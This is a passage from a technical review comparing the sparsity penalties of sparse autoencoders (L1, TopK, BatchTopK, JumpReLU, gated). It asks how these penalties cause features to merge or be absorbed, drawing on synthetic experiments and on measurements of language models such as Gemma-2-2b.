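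Even with a correct dictionary, the designs therefore lose different parts of the input. L1 loses a little of every feature present. TopK drops whole features, possibly strong ones, but only on inputs with more than $k$ features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders drop features below a cutoff, which are faint unless the limit is too tight or the penalty too strong. JumpReLU and gated autoencoders should be the most likely to keep a correct dictionary once they have found one. But training starts from random directions, and these arguments don't settle whether it reaches that dictionary.

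The table compares the designs for an equal perpendicular pair in fixed proportion.

| Design | What it charges for or limits | When merging lowers the loss | What limits merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Total activation | Whenever both features fire, by 29% of the penalty | Error on lone features if there are no spare latents, and what a ReLU encoder can compute |
| TopK | At most $k$ active latents per input, with no charge below that | Only if the input has more than $k$ features, by the error of what would be left out | A $k$ that covers the fullest inputs, though a generous $k$ allows other wrong dictionaries |
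| BatchTopK | An average of $k$ active latents across a batch | If the batch has more features than places, by about $\theta^2$ for a strong pair | A $k$ near the true L0, which keeps the cutoff $\theta$ low |
| JumpReLU with L0 | Number of active latents | Whenever both features would fire separately, by $\lambda_0$ | Strengths that vary, and no gradient from the L0 term to the directions |
| JumpReLU with tanh | Activation, levelling off at 1 per latent | Whenever both features fire, by 29% of the penalty if faint and 50% if strong | Very little gradient towards merging strong features |
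| Gated | L1 on the gate values | Whenever both gates open, by 29% of the gate's penalty | A decoder that learns only from the error at full strength |

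## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

The calculations identify the dictionary with the lowest loss, but training may not find it. In synthetic data we know the features, so we can compute the loss of a correct dictionary and compare it with that of the trained one. If a composite latent gives a lower loss than the correct dictionary, merging reduces the objective, but if it gives a higher loss, training has failed to reach the minimum.

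### Two pairs of features under L1

In their main experiment, Anders and colleagues used the same layout as the earlier four-latent example. Each input has one feature from each pair, and all four combinations are equally common. A small network learned this layout when it compressed the inputs into a plane. They then trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and a unit-norm decoder on points in that plane. They tried five learning rates and five L1 weights, from 0.01 to 1, and show five runs at their main setting.

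In the first version, the two features in an input always have equal strength, so every input lies exactly on a diagonal. The diagonal dictionary then has a 29% lower L1 penalty than the correct one. All five runs learned composites, and only one run had any latent on a true feature. But many of the learned directions did not lie on the diagonals either. Till pointed out in a comment that very few settings came close to the optimum, and suspected that such small autoencoders easily get stuck in local minima.

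In the second version, the two strengths vary independently between 0 and 1. The calculated advantage of the diagonals drops to 6%, yet the autoencoders learned them more cleanly at almost every setting. At high learning rates and low L1 weights, some runs found the true features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with composites, which agrees with the calculation.

One possible reason the smaller incentive gives a cleaner result is that equal strengths put all the inputs on just four rays, which many lopsided dictionaries can reconstruct exactly. Independent strengths spread the inputs over a whole square. A one-layer ReLU encoder with four latents can reconstruct that square exactly only if the latents form two opposite pairs (leaving aside latents that never switch off). Reconstruction error therefore rules out the lopsided dictionaries, and the L1 penalty determines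 only the angle.

The third version adds inputs with a single feature. When these make up 75% of the data, the average L1 penalty is 0.625 on the axes and 0.766 on the diagonals, so the penalty is now 23% higher for composites. More of the lowest-loss runs found the true features than before, but composites remained at some settings, with no clear pattern across learning rates or L1 weights.

The objective doesn't explain those composites, and an autoencoder shouldn't get stuck with its latents on the diagonals. Turning all four latents together by a small angle from the diagonals raises the penalty on pairs and lowers it on lone features. The second effect is larger once lone features make up more than about 57% of inputs. At 50%, which Anders and colleagues also tried, an autoencoder could get stuck on the diagonals, but at 75% the penalty keeps falling until the latents reach the axes.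 So the runs with composites at 75% had probably not finished training, or had settled into some lopsided arrangement.

Large L1 weights are another possible cause, because the calculation assumes nearly exact reconstruction. The loss in this experiment divides the squared error by the squared length of the input. At an L1 weight of 1, the loss is lowest when a latent that should activate at 1.41 activates at only 0.41, so the reconstruction is far from exact.

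Anders and colleagues also tested Till's proposed remedy, an extra loss term that penalizes similarity between decoder directions. Neither of their two variants helped, because the term can't distinguish the diagonals from the axes. The diagonals are at right angles to each other, just as the axes are.

### Whether these composites are errors

Several commenters argued that the autoencoders had succeeded. One pointed out that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes and claimed that the training data contain no information about which pair the experimenters chose. Another, Lawrence Chan, argued that the data do have natural axes, the diagonals. He described the diagonals as the principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) of each of the first two datasets, and pointed out that they have the lower L1 penalty when strengths are equal.

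Evan Anders accepted this for the first dataset, whose true features were not the ones the post had claimed. For the second, Anders agreed that the principal components explained the result. But Anders still saw the general outcome as a failure, because researchers want autoencoders to recover the true features.

The objection is right for data with equal strengths. Every input then lies on one diagonal and needs only one latent, so the composites are the better description.

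When the feature strengths are independent, both commenters overstate their case. As in the first dataset, the data vary equally in every direction, so principal components can't single out the diagonals. But an input's position along one original axis is independent of its position along the other, and no other pair of perpendicular directions has this property. A method that looks for statistically independent directions could therefore recover the true features from the same points. L1 favours the diagonals because the corners of the square are farthest from its centre, and a latent pointing at a corner can represent those long inputs with less total activation. The penalty therefore produces the composites here, and calling them errors seems fair if the aim is to find independent causes.

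When 75% of inputs contain only one feature, those inputs lie exactly on the axes. Composite latents are then errors by either standard, and they also raise the L1 penalty.

None of these autoencoders lost a feature altogether, which Till had worried would happen. As Till replied, that would require some features to be more frequent than others, and in this experiment they are all equally frequent.

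### Absorption at fixed and varying strengths

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the post that *Broken Latents* follows up, tests the case in which a specific feature implies a general one. Its data have four perpendicular features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions, and its L1 autoencoder has four latents. The general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. The specific feature appeared without the general one three times as often as with it, so merging the two would have raised the total loss.

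In the next experiment, the specific feature appeared only alongside the general one, still on 5% of inputs. Absorption was complete. On inputs with both features, the general feature's latent stayed off and the specific feature's latent fired at 1.42, close to the composite's calculated length of 1.414.

Varying the general feature's strength with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the composite fired at 1.37 and the general latent at 0.20. The general latent fell to 0.10 when its feature's strength was 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. On a straight line, it would switch off at a strength of about 0.8, two standard deviations below the mean. Both latents should therefore be active on about 98% of pairs. (The general latent fired at 1.14 for a lone feature of strength 1, so these activations aren't exact lengths.)

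The calculation predicted this pattern for L1. The activations on a typical pair add up to 1.57 instead of 2, but the number of active latents hardly changes, so the pattern would have lowered an L0 penalty by almost nothing.

A third test let the specific feature appear without the general one 5% of the time. The outcome depended on the L1 weight:

| Input | Latent | Weight 0.005 | Weight 0.02 |
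|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | Specific | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| Both features | General | 0.61 | 0 |
| Specific feature alone | Specific | 0.93 | 0.70 |

These numbers fit the geometry of partial absorption. If the specific latent has absorbed a share $\delta$ of the general feature, then on pairs it should activate at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the general latent at $1-\delta$. When the specific feature appears alone, its latent should activate at $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. A share of 0.39 gives 1.07, 0.61 and 0.93, which matches the first column exactly. Full absorption gives 1.41, 0 and 0.71, which is very close to the second.

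At the lower penalty weight, both latents still fire on every pair, so L0 is unchanged on those inputs, but L1 falls by 16%. This partial merger causes a squared error of about 0.13 whenever the specific feature appears alone, which explains why completing the merger required a higher weight.

With a tied encoder, the autoencoder recovered all the features in the fully hierarchical test. It also recovered all ten features in a nine-dimensional space, where cosine similarities between features had magnitudes around 0.1, though it no longer reconstructed the inputs perfectly. An untied autoencoder still showed absorption on the same ten features. These results support the earlier argument that absorption occurs only if the encoder can switch the general latent off.

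### Spare latents and missing latents

*Broken Latents* removes the correlation and adds spare latents. Four perpendicular features of strength 1 each appear independently on 20% of inputs, and the autoencoder has eight latents. With an L1 penalty and an untied encoder, it learned all four features and a composite of the first two, which fired in place of their separate latents whenever both were present. Of the remaining three latents, one duplicated another latent and two never fired.

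Chance co-occurrence on just 4% of inputs was therefore enough to produce a composite when the composite displaced no other latent, as the earlier calculation predicts. However, training produced less merging than the objective rewarded. A composite of the third and fourth features would have lowered the L1 penalty by the same amount without adding error, and three latents were free to represent it.

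The penalties also differ for the duplicate latent. Under L1, two identical latents active at 0.5 add the same penalty as one active at 1, so removing the copy wouldn't lower the penalty. Under L0, the two active copies would add twice the penalty of one.

A tied autoencoder with eight latents learned exactly the four features and left the other four latents unused. It did the same after the experimenters made two of the features depend on a third. The post shows only one trained autoencoder of each kind, so it doesn't establish how often these outcomes occur.

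Tying the encoder doesn't help when there are too few latents. Another test in *Broken Latents* uses 20 features and five latents. When the features were independent, both tied and untied autoencoders learned the five that contribute most to the squared error. *Broken Latents* then made one of the other 15 features appear whenever either of two features among the five did. In the tied autoencoder, the latent for each of those two features took on part of the outside feature and a negative amount of the other feature in the pair. The negative part probably corrects for adding the outside feature twice when both latents fire.

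An even smaller test used autoencoders with a single latent on data with a general feature, two specific features and an independent one. The latent combined the general feature with both specific ones and left out the independent one. Tied and untied autoencoders gave nearly the same result.

Reconstruction alone can explain these last mixtures, because a latent reconstructs more of the input if it also includes features that tend to occur with the one it already represents and have no latent of their own. We should expect the same mixing under L0, so narrow autoencoders are poorly suited to comparing the two penalties.

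### How many pairs get their own latent

Finding a composite in one small autoencoder doesn't tell us how common composites are. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) offer a broader test in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, although they designed it to study sets of active latents, not merging. They trained L1 autoencoders on independent features of strength 1, each present on 20% of inputs, with three runs per setting. They then presented features singly and in pairs. If every feature has its own latent, the latents active for a pair should be all those active for either feature alone.

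The match score is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A score of 1 means the sets are identical. If a composite replaces both separate latents, the score for that pair is 0.

In 50 dimensions, with 10 to 100 features and 8 to 100 latents, average scores were typically between 0.8 and 1. Narrow autoencoders scored lowest. On pairs of features, they mostly failed to activate expected latents and seldom activated unexpected ones. A composite latent that fires only on pairs would count as unexpected, so it doesn't fit this pattern. Bolik and colleagues suspect that features were mixed because there were too few latents. With up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, scores were poor for very narrow autoencoders and rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features.

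These averages are compatible with an occasional composite, like the one in *Broken Latents*, but not with a dictionary that represents most pairs of features by composites. Ten features form 45 pairs, so an autoencoder with 100 latents has room for a composite of every pair, but scores above 0.8 rule that out. If the ten features were instead split into five separate pairs, with one composite for each, the average would fall only to 0.89. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, and 50 composites would lower the average by just 4%.

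Composites that share a feature are also harder for a one-layer encoder to use. If features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, the latents for "1 and 2" and "1 and 3" would both fire and add feature 1 twice. This may partly explain why L1 autoencoders leave so many possible mergers unused.

The same test wouldn't work for TopK because, as Bolik and colleagues note, a TopK autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents can't activate more of them for two features than for one.

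### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* trains BatchTopK autoencoders at several L0 values. The smallest dataset has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each appears on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned the five features correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, the experimenters started training from the correct solution, but the autoencoder moved away from it, so a bad starting point can't explain the result. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared, correlated feature but none of one another's features.

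When the experimenters changed the correlation to −0.4, those four latents took on a negative amount of the shared feature. Across correlations from −0.5 to 0.5, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation, grew with its size, and vanished at zero. Mixing also grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

These two features tend not to appear together, so negative mixing doesn't fit the usual account of merging, in which one latent represents two features that co-occur. The trained constant offset would explain the negative amounts, as in the earlier discussion of TopK.

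A larger dataset has 50 features with random correlations in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, although the probabilities the paper describes, falling evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, would give 9.9. Autoencoders with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was at least partly wrong, and mixing was worst among frequent features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct and others were mixtures, as the earlier example of a generous TopK limit suggests.

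At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder learned an incorrect dictionary with a mean squared error of 2.73, 44% lower than the 4.88 of a correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. The training objective therefore favours the incorrect dictionary, and a better optimiser would not recover the true features.

An L0 limit that is too low early in training can also leave mixed latents that persist after the limit is corrected. The experimenters started some autoencoders at an L0 of 20, gradually lowered it to the correct value of 11, and then trained for another 5,000 steps. These autoencoders learned the correct features. Others started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 on the same schedule. They kept many of their mixed latents, even though a correct dictionary would reconstruct the inputs better at an L0 of 11.

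The paper repeated its main comparison with JumpReLU autoencoders trained with Anthropic's tanh penalty. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. The average similarity between decoder directions, which rises when latents mix the same features, was lowest near that same L0.

We would expect a plateau like this if few features are faint enough to fall near the cutoff. It also suggests that merging was limited, because widespread merging would have pulled L0 below 11. But the random correlations in this dataset are a mild test. A penalty that counts strong latents rewards merging most when features fire in fixed proportion, and no pair in this dataset does.

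### L1 and TopK on the same data

Unlike the experiments so far, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trains both L1 and TopK autoencoders on one dataset. The data come from a small network that compresses 32 independent features into eight dimensions. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network dropped the ten least important features and kept 22, so an input contains on average about 1.1 features the autoencoder could find. Each autoencoder has 128 latents, and a feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign. The table gives averages over three runs.

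| Autoencoder | Average L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=4$ | 4.00 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, weight 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, $k=6$ | 6.00 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| L1, weight 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK, $k=9$ | 8.99 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1, weight 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, $k=13$ | 12.92 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1, weight 0.003 | 14.68 | 0.0031 | 15% |

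The first two rows probably overstate TopK's advantage, because their L0 values differ and recovery changes quickly in this range. If TopK's recovery falls steadily between $k=4$ and $k=6$, it would be about 90% at an L0 of 4.42. That would leave a gap of 13 points, not much more than the 11-point standard deviation of the L1 runs. At higher L0, the two methods recover similar shares.

Chance also explains some of the lower scores. In eight dimensions, 128 random directions would "recover" about 11% of features by this standard, which matches the score for TopK with $k=13$. The standard also ignores sign, so one latent can count for two opposite features. In the audit's retrained $k=4$ autoencoder, two of the 22 matches were latents that pointed opposite to the matched feature and never fired for it.

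Shrinkage accounts for more of the difference in squared error than merging does. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the earlier formula gives a shrinkage error of 0.0025 per active latent, or 0.011 for 4.42 active latents, out of a total error of 0.0143. As a test, the audit kept the same latents active and adjusted only their strengths, which removed 91% of the L1 autoencoder's error and raised its activations by 22.5% on average. TopK's activations barely changed under the same adjustment.

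A larger problem with using this comparison to test merging is that it measures only whether each feature has a latent among the 128. With over 100 latents to spare, an autoencoder could contain dozens of composites and still score 100%. But the data provide a clean contrast in incentives. Fewer than 1% of inputs contain more than four of the 22 features, so TopK with $k=4$ gives almost no incentive to merge features, whereas L1 rewards merging on every input with two. Counting the composites in these autoencoders would directly test the calculations.

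### A larger benchmark

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compare L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on synthetic data meant to resemble a language model's activations. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 34 features per input. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature appears only when a more general one does. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. During training, a controller adjusts the weights of the L1 and JumpReLU sparsity penalties to reach a chosen L0, so that the autoencoders can be compared at the same L0. The main tests cover L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs each.

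Two of the scores are relevant to merging. One pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. The other, F1, measures how well a latent's firing predicts its feature's presence, penalising both false alarms and misses. JumpReLU, used here with a true L0 penalty, had almost the same F1 as BatchTopK at L0 values of 20 and 25.

No design recovered the features fully. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of their latents, had the best F1, about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the most frequent features, so the input contained the information needed to detect those features.

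L1 had no consistent rank, but with hierarchies up to six levels deep it did poorly on every measure, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK did better. This difference is in the direction we would expect if L1 encourages absorption more than L0 does. But the structure of this data makes absorption favourable under either penalty, because a specific feature's strength scales with that of its general feature, so the ratio between them varies by only around a tenth in the standard configuration.

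When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made strengths vary much more, the order changed and L1 had the best average cosine similarity. They don't know why L1 did so well. Based on the calculations, we would expect the opposite, since varying strengths remove most of the L0 reward for merging but leave much of the L1 reward. However, their formula sets negative strengths to zero. With a mean between 4 and 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the largest they tried, about a third of the features that should appear contribute nothing. The number of features per input falls from 34 to about 23 or fewer, while the autoencoders stay at an L0 of 25. A limit that was too low is now about right or slightly too high, which by itself could change how much each design mixes features.

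Both results are harder to interpret because there is only one latent for every four features. With so few latents, mixing features lowers reconstruction error under any penalty, as in the five-latent test. An average cosine similarity can't distinguish those mixtures from the ones that L1 or L0 adds, or a few complete mergers from many slight tilts. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 to each, and one tilted 10 degrees from its feature has a similarity of 0.98 to it.

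Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for synthetic data, including the number of features, their correlations and the depth of their hierarchies. They also assume that every feature is a single direction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model.

The most important unknown in comparing L1 and L0 is how much the ratio between two features' strengths varies. The *Broken Latents* pair test and the set-level study both fix every strength at 1, where L0 should reward merging most. Drawing the strengths independently would make L1 look worse instead, and synthetic data cannot show which choice resembles a language model.

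## Measurements on language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers can't count composites or compute the loss of a correct dictionary on real activations. They have to infer merging from the latents' directions and firing patterns. Each of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to merging, and in most comparisons the designs differ in more than the penalty.

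### Decomposing latents with a second autoencoder

In 2024, Bussmann, Pearce and others trained a second, much smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first. The second autoencoder reconstructs each of these directions from a few of its own. It has too few latents to memorise its inputs, so its latents have to represent components that many inputs share. A "red triangle" composite should decompose into 0.71 of "red" plus 0.71 of "triangle". *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) recounts the best-known example, in which a latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues use this method to argue that autoencoders don't find a unique and complete list of atomic features.

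That latent could be a pure composite of three features that often occur together. It could also come from absorption, if the network has a feature for Einstein and the latent for it also contains three general features. Or the network's direction for Einstein may lie close to its directions for scientists and Germans. The part of the latent that the second autoencoder can't reconstruct helps identify a pure composite, which leaves no remainder. An absorbing latent with four equal components leaves a quarter of its squared length, the part specific to Einstein. But a network direction that overlaps with three others can leave the same remainder, so this test can't tell absorption from overlap. Levinson grants that a latent for Einstein may be worth having anyway.

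Levinson also turns the method into a training penalty. The second autoencoder trains alongside the first, and each decoder direction $d_i$ adds to the first one's loss in proportion to

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is the second autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The penalty is near 1 for a direction that is easy to reconstruct and near 0 for one that isn't. Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large with BatchTopK for both autoencoders. The first had 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64, and the second had 1,800 latents and an L0 of 8. The average correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5%. Scores for how well a written description predicts a latent's firing rose by 7.6%, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

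The fall in correlation is weak evidence of less merging. The ordinary autoencoder in the comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but Levinson reports about 0.00215 for four other autoencoders trained without the penalty. If the settings were the same, the reduction relative to those four is about 2%.

Merging can also lower the correlation between latents. Suppose two features appear together on 4% of inputs and each appears alone on 1%. Separate latents for the two features have a correlation of 0.79. If a composite latent fires when both features appear, and the separate latents fire only when their feature appears alone, the three pairwise correlations all lie between −0.01 and −0.02.

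Levinson's examples raise a similar doubt. The ordinary autoencoder had one latent for the word "too", and the penalised one had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". Each occurrence of the word has only one of these senses, so the ordinary latent can't be a merger of two senses that fire together. It may have been a correct latent for the word, and the penalty may have replaced it with two latents that each combine the word with one sense. The original latent's description scored 0.73, and the descriptions of the two new latents scored 0.68 and 0.17.

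In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) penalise high cosine similarity between latents' directions, much like the penalty that failed in the four-latent synthetic experiment. On language models, they report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features than with traditional autoencoders. Composition may have fallen less because composites that have replaced the separate latents altogether can be perpendicular to each other, and the penalty then has no effect on them. The penalty does discourage an absorbing latent, which has a similarity of up to 0.71 to the general feature's latent (for perpendicular features of equal strength).

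Both methods change how much an autoencoder merges features without changing its sparsity penalty, so neither result shows whether L1 or L0 rewards merging more.

### Similarity between decoder directions

*Sparse but Wrong* uses a simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. If two latents each contain a share $\gamma$ of the same feature, their cosine similarity increases by about $\gamma^2$.

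Random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, have an average similarity of 0.0166. If every latent took on a share of 0.1 of the same feature, the average would rise to about 0.0185. Ordinary composites would change it much less. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, so if 10,000 latents were composites, each with a similarity of 0.71 to the latents for its two features, the average would rise by less than 0.2%. The average can therefore reveal many latents each containing a little of the same features, which a tight limit on active latents should cause, but it would not reveal most of the composites that an L1 penalty rewards when the autoencoder has spare latents.

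The average can also rise without any merging, because a network may place related features close together, and a correct dictionary would then have similar directions too. The average also includes latents that never fire, whose directions the reconstruction error doesn't train.

*Sparse but Wrong* trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens and a range of L0 values. In both models, similarity rose sharply at low L0, as it had on synthetic data. On layer 7 of Llama, the curve had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum was somewhere within a long, shallow stretch. The paper warns about such broad minima and recommends using the measure to rule out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, rather than to find the best value.

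In both models the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing also worked best. Sparse probing picks the few latents that best separate texts with a known property from texts without it, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The paper used a benchmark of more than 100 such tasks. Mixed latents should make a classifier worse, but so should a tight limit on L0, even with a perfect dictionary, because weakly active features often miss the cutoff and their latents stay off. The drop in probing performance below 200 is therefore consistent with mixing but doesn't show that mixing caused it.

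Most of the public autoencoders checked in the paper have an L0 below 100. If the estimate of about 200 is right, such tight limits may explain much of the merging that people find in public autoencoders, whichever penalty was used in training.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK on the same layer

*Sparse but Wrong* compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, training both on a billion tokens. At low L0, both had high similarity between decoder latents and poor probing performance. The calculations predict this, since both designs leave out features below a cutoff.

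The BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders diverged at high L0. Similarity was lowest near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Above those values, similarity rose much less for JumpReLU, and its probing scores stayed much better. This also fits the calculations, because the JumpReLU autoencoders were trained with Anthropic's tanh penalty, which discourages the wrong dictionaries that BatchTopK allows when its L0 limit is high.

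The paper suggests that the thresholds may be responsible instead. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, perhaps because the shared cutoff was too strict for some and too loose for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, and these spread further apart as L0 rose. JumpReLU was also trained differently, with a lower learning rate, a penalty that increased over the first 100 million tokens, and gradients that passed through the thresholds to the other parameters. The comparison can't separate these possible causes, and it includes no L1 autoencoder.

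### The first-letter test

A test for absorption needs a general feature that the model clearly represents. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token. If the latent for "starts with S" fires on most such tokens but not on "snake", the latent for "snake" has probably absorbed the letter. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests, extended the method to partial absorption:

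1. Train a simple classifier for each letter on the model's own activations, and use its direction as the feature.
2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the one that best predicts the letter, and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. On each token that the classifier gets right, add up the main latents' contributions along the letter's direction. If the total, $M$, is less than the activation's own extent in that direction, add up the positive contributions of all other latents, $A$.

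The score for the token is $A/(A+M)$, or zero if the main latents account for everything. In the idealised case from the earlier calculations, a specific latent has absorbed a share $\delta$ of a general feature of strength 1. It contributes $\delta$ along the general feature's direction and the general latent contributes $1-\delta$, so the score is $\delta$. The test is therefore the closest available check on the prediction that L1 rewards partial absorption and L0 barely does.

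Even a correct dictionary scores above zero. Suppose 80 latents are active at strength 1 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and their directions overlap with the letter's direction only by chance. Their positive overlaps add up to about 0.66, compared with 1 from the correct main latent, so any token that passes the check in step 3 scores about 0.4. Without shrinkage, about half of all tokens would pass by chance. If an L1 penalty makes every activation 0.1 too low, about 70% would pass, and the average score would rise from 0.20 to 0.28 even with no absorption.

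Chance overlap can't explain most of the measured absorption. It would raise the absorption score as L0 grows, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. It could still add to a difference in score between L1 and designs without shrinkage.

The classifier's direction is another source of doubt. The network may have learned a direction for "snake" that already includes the letter, in which case the "snake" latent is correct and only appears to have absorbed something.

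### Comparing designs at similar L0

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on identical data in the same order, at up to three widths, and aimed for the same six L0 values from 20 to 640. Designs with a penalty weight didn't always hit the target exactly. They present the absorption scores as plots and describe the main differences in words. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with about 65,000 latents:

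- ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more absorption than every other design, including gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.
- p-annealing, which moves from L1 towards L0 during training, consistently had less absorption than gated autoencoders.
- Matryoshka autoencoders had the least.

This is the order we would expect if L1 causes more absorption. The most useful comparison is between L1 and p-annealing, because both use an ordinary ReLU encoder and differ mainly in the power $p$. When feature strengths stay in fixed proportion, a lower $p$ rewards full absorption more, so p-annealing should have absorbed more. When strengths vary too much for full absorption, a lower $p$ rewards partial absorption less. For example, if a specific latent absorbs half of a general feature of equal strength, the penalty falls by 19% at $p=1$ but only 5% at $p=0.2$. The lower absorption under p-annealing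 therefore suggests that strengths vary considerably in Gemma, at least for first letters.

Gated autoencoders also fit the calculations, in which their penalty puts less pressure on the decoder directions than an ordinary L1 penalty does.

Several other differences could produce the same order. L1 causes more shrinkage than the other penalties, which by itself can raise the first-letter score. The designs may also have had different numbers of dead latents, and so different working widths. Absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. The suite has just over 200 autoencoders, or about one training run for each combination of design, width, L0 and model.

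In sparse probing, ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200 had the best scores for classifiers limited to one latent. This complicates the earlier result, because absorption should hurt such classifiers by making the general latent miss some of its cases. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that probing scores fall in a narrow range and separate the designs poorly.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's one-latent test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The scores varied enough that two single results must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable. In a newer version of the test with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 is enough. Chanin then trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each, and a different variant scored highest on the original one-latent test each time. The audit didn't cover the absorption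 test, so nobody knows how much of the order above would stay the same in new training runs.

L0 penalties don't prevent absorption either. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU autoencoders with 16,000 to a million latents. Absorption again got worse with width.

### "The" in mathematics and "the" in physics

The earliest evidence of merging in a language model is feature splitting, in which wider autoencoders replace one latent with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found that an autoencoder with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while one with 16,384 had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suspected that the network itself has even finer features and that a narrow autoencoder summarises them.

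Till interprets the same result as merging in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. If the network has separate features for "the", for mathematics and for topology, a narrow autoencoder has enough latents for only the most common combinations of features. A wider one can also give rarer combinations their own latents, so its latents become more specific even though the network's features haven't changed.

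The calculations partly support Till, since both penalties can reward such composites when there are spare latents. But an autoencoder would also learn "the in topology" if the network really had that feature, so the incentive alone doesn't show whether the latent is a real feature or a product of the penalty.

Till proposed checking whether the direction for "the in mathematics" is roughly the sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematics. The Einstein decomposition is a similar test, and both have the same weakness, since a network could place a genuine fine feature near such a sum. Till also proposed testing whether a penalty on similar directions harms reconstruction, as it should if the network has clusters of similar features. One reader tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 rose from about 17 to 18.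 This slightly supports Till's view, but the experiment was quick and had only one run per condition.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between autoencoders and found two distinct groups, those with a close counterpart and those with none. Many of the latents without a counterpart were still easy to interpret. We would expect this if each autoencoder learns a different subset of many possible composites, or if the network has far more fine features than one autoencoder can hold.

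*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that larger autoencoders recover a growing set of stable features in two embedding models (models that turn text into vectors for search and comparison). According to the paper, these are likely to be the network's atomic features. But a composite of two features that very often occur together could be just as stable, because it lowers the loss in every autoencoder that has room for it.

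A more direct test would use the activations themselves. It would take the average activation for "the" in mathematical text, subtract the average for "the" elsewhere and the average for other words in mathematical text, and add back the average for other words elsewhere. If the network only adds a "the" feature to a mathematics feature, the result should be close to zero or lie along those two directions. A consistent remainder in another direction would mean that the network represents the combination separately. Such a remainder is quite plausible in the layer Bricken and colleagues studied, because its neurons can respond to combinations.

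The first-letter results suggest that at least some specific latents have taken over part of a general feature. That makes Till's reading likely for some cases of splitting, but it may not hold for "the" in topology, where no one has shown that the general and specific parts are separate in the network.

### Predictions with and without evidence

| Prediction from the calculations | Evidence from language models |
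|---|---|
| Too few active latents make the remaining ones mix features | Decoder similarity rises at low L0 in Gemma and Llama |
| A generous limit allows wrong dictionaries that a penalty on active latents discourages | BatchTopK gets worse than JumpReLU at high L0, but thresholds and training also differ |
| When strengths vary, L1 rewards partial absorption more than penalties closer to L0 do | L1 has more absorption than p-annealing, but shrinkage may add to the difference |
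| Spare latents encourage merging under both penalties | Absorption gets worse with width in all the designs in SAEBench |
| L1 favours merging strong pairs, while L0 also rewards merging in a faint feature | None of these studies tests it |
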